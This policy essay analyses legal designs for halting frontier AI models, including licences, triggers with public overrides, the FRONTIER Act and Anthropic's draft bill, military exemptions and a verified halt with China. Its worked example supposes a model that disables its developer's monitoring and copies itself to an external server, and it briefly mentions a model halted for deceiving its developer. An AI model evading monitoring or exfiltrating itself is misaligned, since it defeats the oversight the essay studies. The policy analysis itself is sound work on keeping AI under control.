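The Federal Aviation Administration has a mixed record. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the agency let the model fly for three more days while China, the European Union and others grounded it. The agency had relied on Boeing employees for much of the plane's certification, so it still depended on the company for knowledge. But once it grounded the plane, it kept it grounded for 20 months, even though the MAX was the main product of a major exporter and defence contractor.

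The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to order a halt to the Homeland Security Department, which is less involved in warfare than the Pentagon but is still a security agency. The bill would also make companies build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Any regulator would need those means to enforce a halt.

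### Licences and waiting periods

A licensing law would require developers to get official approval before running a model. If officials delayed or disagreed, the model would stay off instead of continuing to run, as happens now.

Suppose that three officials must all agree before the government acts, and that each independently has a 30 per cent chance of wanting to stop a particular model. If they must agree to halt it, the chance of a halt is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If they must agree to license it, the chance that all three approve is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the chance that the model stops is about 66 per cent, even though the officials are just as reluctant to stop it.

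This assumes that the officials decide independently. Officials who answer to one President will tend to agree, which narrows the gap, and if they always agreed, the licence would make no difference.

A licence could cover training as well as release, if developers needed one before starting a run above a set amount of computation. Under licensing, an agency that relies on a model, such as the Pentagon, could no longer protect its supplier by raising doubts until others lost interest in a halt. It would have to push for an approval that someone would have to sign.

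The details of a licensing law can easily undo this. If a licence lasts ten years, anyone who wants to stop the model in the second year must again persuade officials to act. If the law treats an application as approved once a deadline passes, inaction again favours the developer. The race argument would also be at its most persuasive here, because a licence requirement could slow every new model, not just the dangerous ones.

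Rasser recounts that Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, said the White House was studying a review of new AI models similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A few weeks later, in June 2026, Trump ruled out mandatory licensing. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, argues that only a new law can make such a review mandatory, since Congress has considered the subject for years and chosen not to act.

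Waiting periods are a milder version of the same idea. In early December, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would support one for AI systems that help build their successors, according to the Chinese news report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026). Developers would have to pause between rounds so that testers could catch up, without an official having to order it. But a waiting period ends on schedule even if the tests go badly, unless someone has the power to extend it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

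### Triggers with a public override

A law could also require a halt when a specified event occurs, unless a named official publicly overrides it. The Nunn–McCurdy law already applies a similar rule to Pentagon weapons purchases. The Pentagon must end a programme whose unit cost rises at least 25 per cent above the current baseline, unless the Defense Secretary certifies to Congress that the programme is essential to national security and meets several other tests.

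Officials have usually overridden the cost trigger. In 2024 the estimated cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile rose 81 per cent, to about $141 billion, and the Pentagon certified the programme and continued it. But in 2008 it let the trigger end a new Army scout helicopter, and the Army kept flying its old ones. Two cases prove little, but they fit the expectation that officials will override the trigger for systems they think they cannot do without.

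The rule may still help in closer cases. In the earlier worked example, a halt cost officials who relied on the model $3 billion more than it averted. If publicly overriding a trigger did them more political damage than that, they would let the halt go ahead. A secret override would do them almost no damage, so making overrides public matters more than requiring a signature. In wartime, even a public override might do them little damage.

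*A red line and oversight framework for government AI* proposes that each company selling AI to governments have an internal body review whether government contracts meet its standards. The chief executive could ignore the body's findings, and the only check would be an annual report to staff recording how often this happened.

Someone also has to declare that the trigger has occurred. After the July break-ins, no official had a duty to decide whether OpenAI's agents had reached the level of risk at which the company had promised to pause. If officials who use the model get to make that decision, they may be able to avoid a halt without the override, by finding that the trigger has not occurred.

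### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main AI safety bill before Congress in October was the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the draft's terms.

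| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders a halt | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| What the order can stop | Training, release and use inside the company | Release or use |
| Danger required | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of the same size |
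| Proof needed to begin | The Secretary's preliminary determination | A case that persuades a judge who owes the department no deference |
| When a court can step in | Usually after a final order | Before the halt |
| Outside evaluators | The government licenses them | They certify themselves |

The FRONTIER Act would fill the largest gap in today's powers by letting the Secretary stop a developer from training a model. The Secretary would have to consult only a new Under Secretary for AI Security and could act even if that official disagreed. The Pentagon would have no formal chance to object.

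But the Secretary would not have to act. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours "for consideration". The Secretary would have to give written reasons for issuing or lifting a final order, but not for ignoring the evaluator. A short amendment could require the Secretary to publish reasons for refusing to act.

The orders also expire by default, so the model comes back on if officials do nothing. A one-year halt would take five decisions: a provisional order of 45 days, a final order of 90, and three renewals, each requiring a new finding that the danger was still imminent. This schedule suits an emergency but not a long training halt, because a half-trained model may not threaten anyone for months, and the agencies waiting for it could object again at each renewal.

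Anthropic's draft would require a judge to agree to any halt, so a Secretary could not halt a company out of spite. But a judge could halt a model only after the department files a petition, and a Secretary who did not want a halt could still decline to file.

The government's reliance on a model could also make a court less willing to halt it. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. As a user, the Pentagon could describe that harm in detail. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. In wartime, judges might defer to a commander's evidence for keeping a model, as the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon in April.

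Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, and that the bar must not be so high "that the power never gets used". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this statement and rejects it. Mowshowitz thinks the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent.

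The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft might also prevent officials from restricting a model the way they did in June. The Act makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could perhaps still use export controls by citing another danger, such as a foreign army's access to the model. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft bars every other agency from suspending a model, but Cimino says it leaves export controls and other national-security powers in place.

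### State powers

If a state could halt a frontier developer, the officials deciding whether to do so would give little weight to the Pentagon's needs or the race with China. California is the obvious candidate because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there.

Existing state laws stop well short of authorizing a halt. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mostly about disclosure, though the Illinois legislature added independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A state that wanted a halt would need a new law or a court order under its general laws on dangerous conduct. The state generally could not regulate federal operations, so the armed forces could probably keep whatever they had installed. It would also have reasons to be lenient, because the companies and their staff pay a lot of tax and a developer could move its training to a friendlier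 state.

Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws through the courts and through legislation. An executive order by President Trump created a task force to challenge the laws in court, and Axios expected in March that its first targets would be the California and New York laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year override of state AI laws in the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

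The FRONTIER Act's own override has no end date but is narrower. It stops states from imposing new duties on developers over disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The audit clause also bars states from requiring approval before training or release as a way to limit catastrophic risk, which would rule out a state licence. The override does not mention state orders to suspend a model, and it does not affect general laws. Anthropic's draft went further and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. Amodei has since conceded that the draft's override was too broad, and now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum.

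Congress may be unable to pass any federal law without an override of state laws. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an override before Trahan agreed, according to LawAI, a legal research group, and Cimino says that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law without one. Such a law would take powers away from state officials, who do not use the models for defence, and give a power to the Commerce Secretary, whose colleagues do. If the Secretary never used it, halts would be even less likely than before.

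### Exemptions for the security agencies

Congress could pass a permanent exemption that lets security agencies keep their existing models while training stops. An agency that knew it would lose nothing at first would have much less reason to fight a halt. The Commerce Secretary wrote an exemption in June 2026, two weeks after the order, but a permanent one would reassure agencies before anyone proposed a halt.

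The agencies would still want newer models, so the race argument would remain. They would also need the developer to stay in business and keep a few engineers working on the old model. If the exemption also covered training for military purposes, a developer could keep building the same model under a defence contract, and the halt would have very little effect.

The most serious objection is that the exempted use may be the riskiest one. Security agencies use models to break into foreign networks and find targets, on secret systems that outside evaluators cannot inspect. A model halted for deceiving its developer may be more dangerous inside the Pentagon than in ordinary office work.

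The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so what the armed forces might lawfully do with a model apparently would not be grounds for the Secretary to halt it.

The military can be exempt from a halt and still be supervised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license the Navy's reactors, but the Navy's own nuclear office has run them for decades without a known reactor accident. That office had engineers who understood reactors very well, though, and no agency yet understands frontier models as thoroughly. A narrower exemption could let agencies keep using an older model but not the one that caused the halt, and could expire after six months unless someone publicly renewed it.

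### Copies held by the government

The government could require each developer to deposit a copy of its model weights, which a security agency could run if the developer went bankrupt or had to stop serving the model. Banks and hospitals sometimes make similar arrangements for software they depend on. With a copy, the government would not have to worry that a long training halt might put a supplier out of business and end access to its existing models. The Pentagon already had part of this protection for the versions of Claude it had installed.

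The agency would need its own chips and engineers to run the copy, and the model would fall behind newer ones. Thieves would have another place to steal it from. A government with its own copy could also ignore the developer's conditions of use, including Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, so a company might resist the deposit for reasons unrelated to avoiding a halt. And if the government needed to get rid of the model because the model itself was dangerous, keeping a copy would defeat the purpose.

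### Buying from several companies

Buying from several developers, as the Pentagon now does, gives an agency less reason to oppose a halt of any one of them.

Having alternative suppliers makes a halt easier only if their models are good substitutes. In May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described one set of officials phasing out Anthropic's products while another tried to give agencies more access to the company's Mythos model, which no other supplier could match.

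Buying from several AI companies does not make it easier to halt the whole industry, and it may make it harder. An agency that feels protected against the loss of any single supplier will rely on AI for more of its work, so it would lose more if every model stopped. It would then need a fallback that isn't a frontier model, such as older software that still works and staff who practise using it. Maintaining that fallback costs money every year, and a department that is closing old tools to save money is unlikely to do so voluntarily.

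### A verified halt with China

Only a halt that also binds Chinese developers directly addresses the race argument. Both countries would stop training above a set limit and let inspectors verify that they had, perhaps after the kind of trade pressure Goldstein and Salib propose. A US law requiring a halt under set conditions might help the negotiations, because Beijing has good reason to doubt a promise that the next President could drop.

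Military exemptions would make a mutual halt hard to verify, because the chips that run a model can also train one. Inspectors would want access to large data centres, but security agencies would want to keep theirs closed. The United States and China would each suspect the other of training new models in exempt facilities.

A limit on the size of exempt facilities could ease this. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and works at 40 per cent of its capacity. A facility with 10,000 such chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under ten months, but one with 1,000 would need about eight years. The smaller facility might be enough for targeting but not for two million office users, who would have to use models in data centres open to inspectors. Newer chips are several times faster, so a treaty would have to limit total computing power rather than the number of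 chips. Each side would still have to make sure that the other had no hidden facilities.

### One trigger under two designs

Suppose outside testers report that a developer's newest model has switched off the company's monitoring and copied itself to an external server. The Pentagon uses the model in Maven, and the developer is three months into training its successor. Under the imagined licence, the report suspends the developer's right to train or serve the model. Security agencies may keep running existing models for six months, and the President may override the suspension in a published order.

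| Step | Who acts today | Can reliance stop it? | Who acts under the licence | Can reliance stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the escape | The developer or its testers, if they choose | No, but they may stay silent | The testers, within 72 hours | No |
| Decide that it justifies a halt | The Commerce Secretary or the White House, with no deadline | Yes | Nobody, since the report is enough | No |
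| Withdraw the model from the public | The Commerce Secretary, by signing an order | Yes | The developer, or it breaks the law | No |
| Stop the successor's training | An official who can find a suitable statute | Yes, as can the race argument | The developer, or it breaks the law | No |
| Stop the military's own use | The Commerce Secretary, by refusing an exemption | Yes | Nobody for six months | Yes, when Congress wrote the exemption |
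| End the halt | The Commerce Secretary, at any time | Yes, by ending it early | The regulator, or the President in public | Yes, through the override |

Under today's design, officials can impose a halt very quickly when they want one, as they did in June using export controls. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called that use of the controls unprecedented. The July break-ins resembled this trigger much more closely than the June case did, but officials issued no public order after them.

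Under the licence, much of the argument would take place earlier, before the danger had materialised. The Pentagon could ask Congress for a longer exemption, a higher threshold for the testers' report, or a regulator drawn from its own staff. It would have no operation in progress to cite in support, though its opponents would have no victim to cite either. Even if Congress refused these requests, the model that had escaped would keep running inside Maven for six months, unless the exemption covered only older models.

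### Capture, abuse and speed

Critics of stronger regulation, such as David Sacks, usually begin by warning of regulatory capture. Rasser replies that the present arrangement is already open to capture, but that does not make a new agency safe from it. Evaluators are a likely weak point. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could choose and pay evaluators who had certified themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act's licences should help with that, but they would not address the more direct threat to a halt, which is that the security agencies could capture a regulator by supplying its experts and classified evidence.

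A government could use an easy halt power to punish a critic as well as to stop a reluctant supplier. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile Secretary could take a developer's models offline for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $8.5 billion in that time. The company could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. Before a final order, a judge could consider whether the law was constitutional, but apparently not whether the Secretary had used it for revenge. By contrast, Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within a month of the designation.

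The bill gives companies some protection against baseless orders by requiring the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and barring a second provisional order on the same facts. Anthropic's draft, which gives a judge a role, protects companies better. Congress could combine the two by letting the Secretary halt a model at once and requiring a court to review the order within a week or two. A baseless order would then cost a developer days of revenue instead of weeks, without delaying a Secretary who has real evidence.

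Speed is a smaller problem for most of these designs than it seems. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could take effect as quickly as the June letter, without notice if the danger left no time for it. Courts can also issue temporary orders quickly without hearing the other side, and Mowshowitz notes that workplace safety law already lets the Labor Department ask a court for one. Preparing the evidence would probably take longer than getting an order signed. Rasser's 72-hour review depends on the agency having tested the model before release, so that it has only one new claim to check. If the developer had never submitted the model, the reviewers would have no earlier test results to work from.
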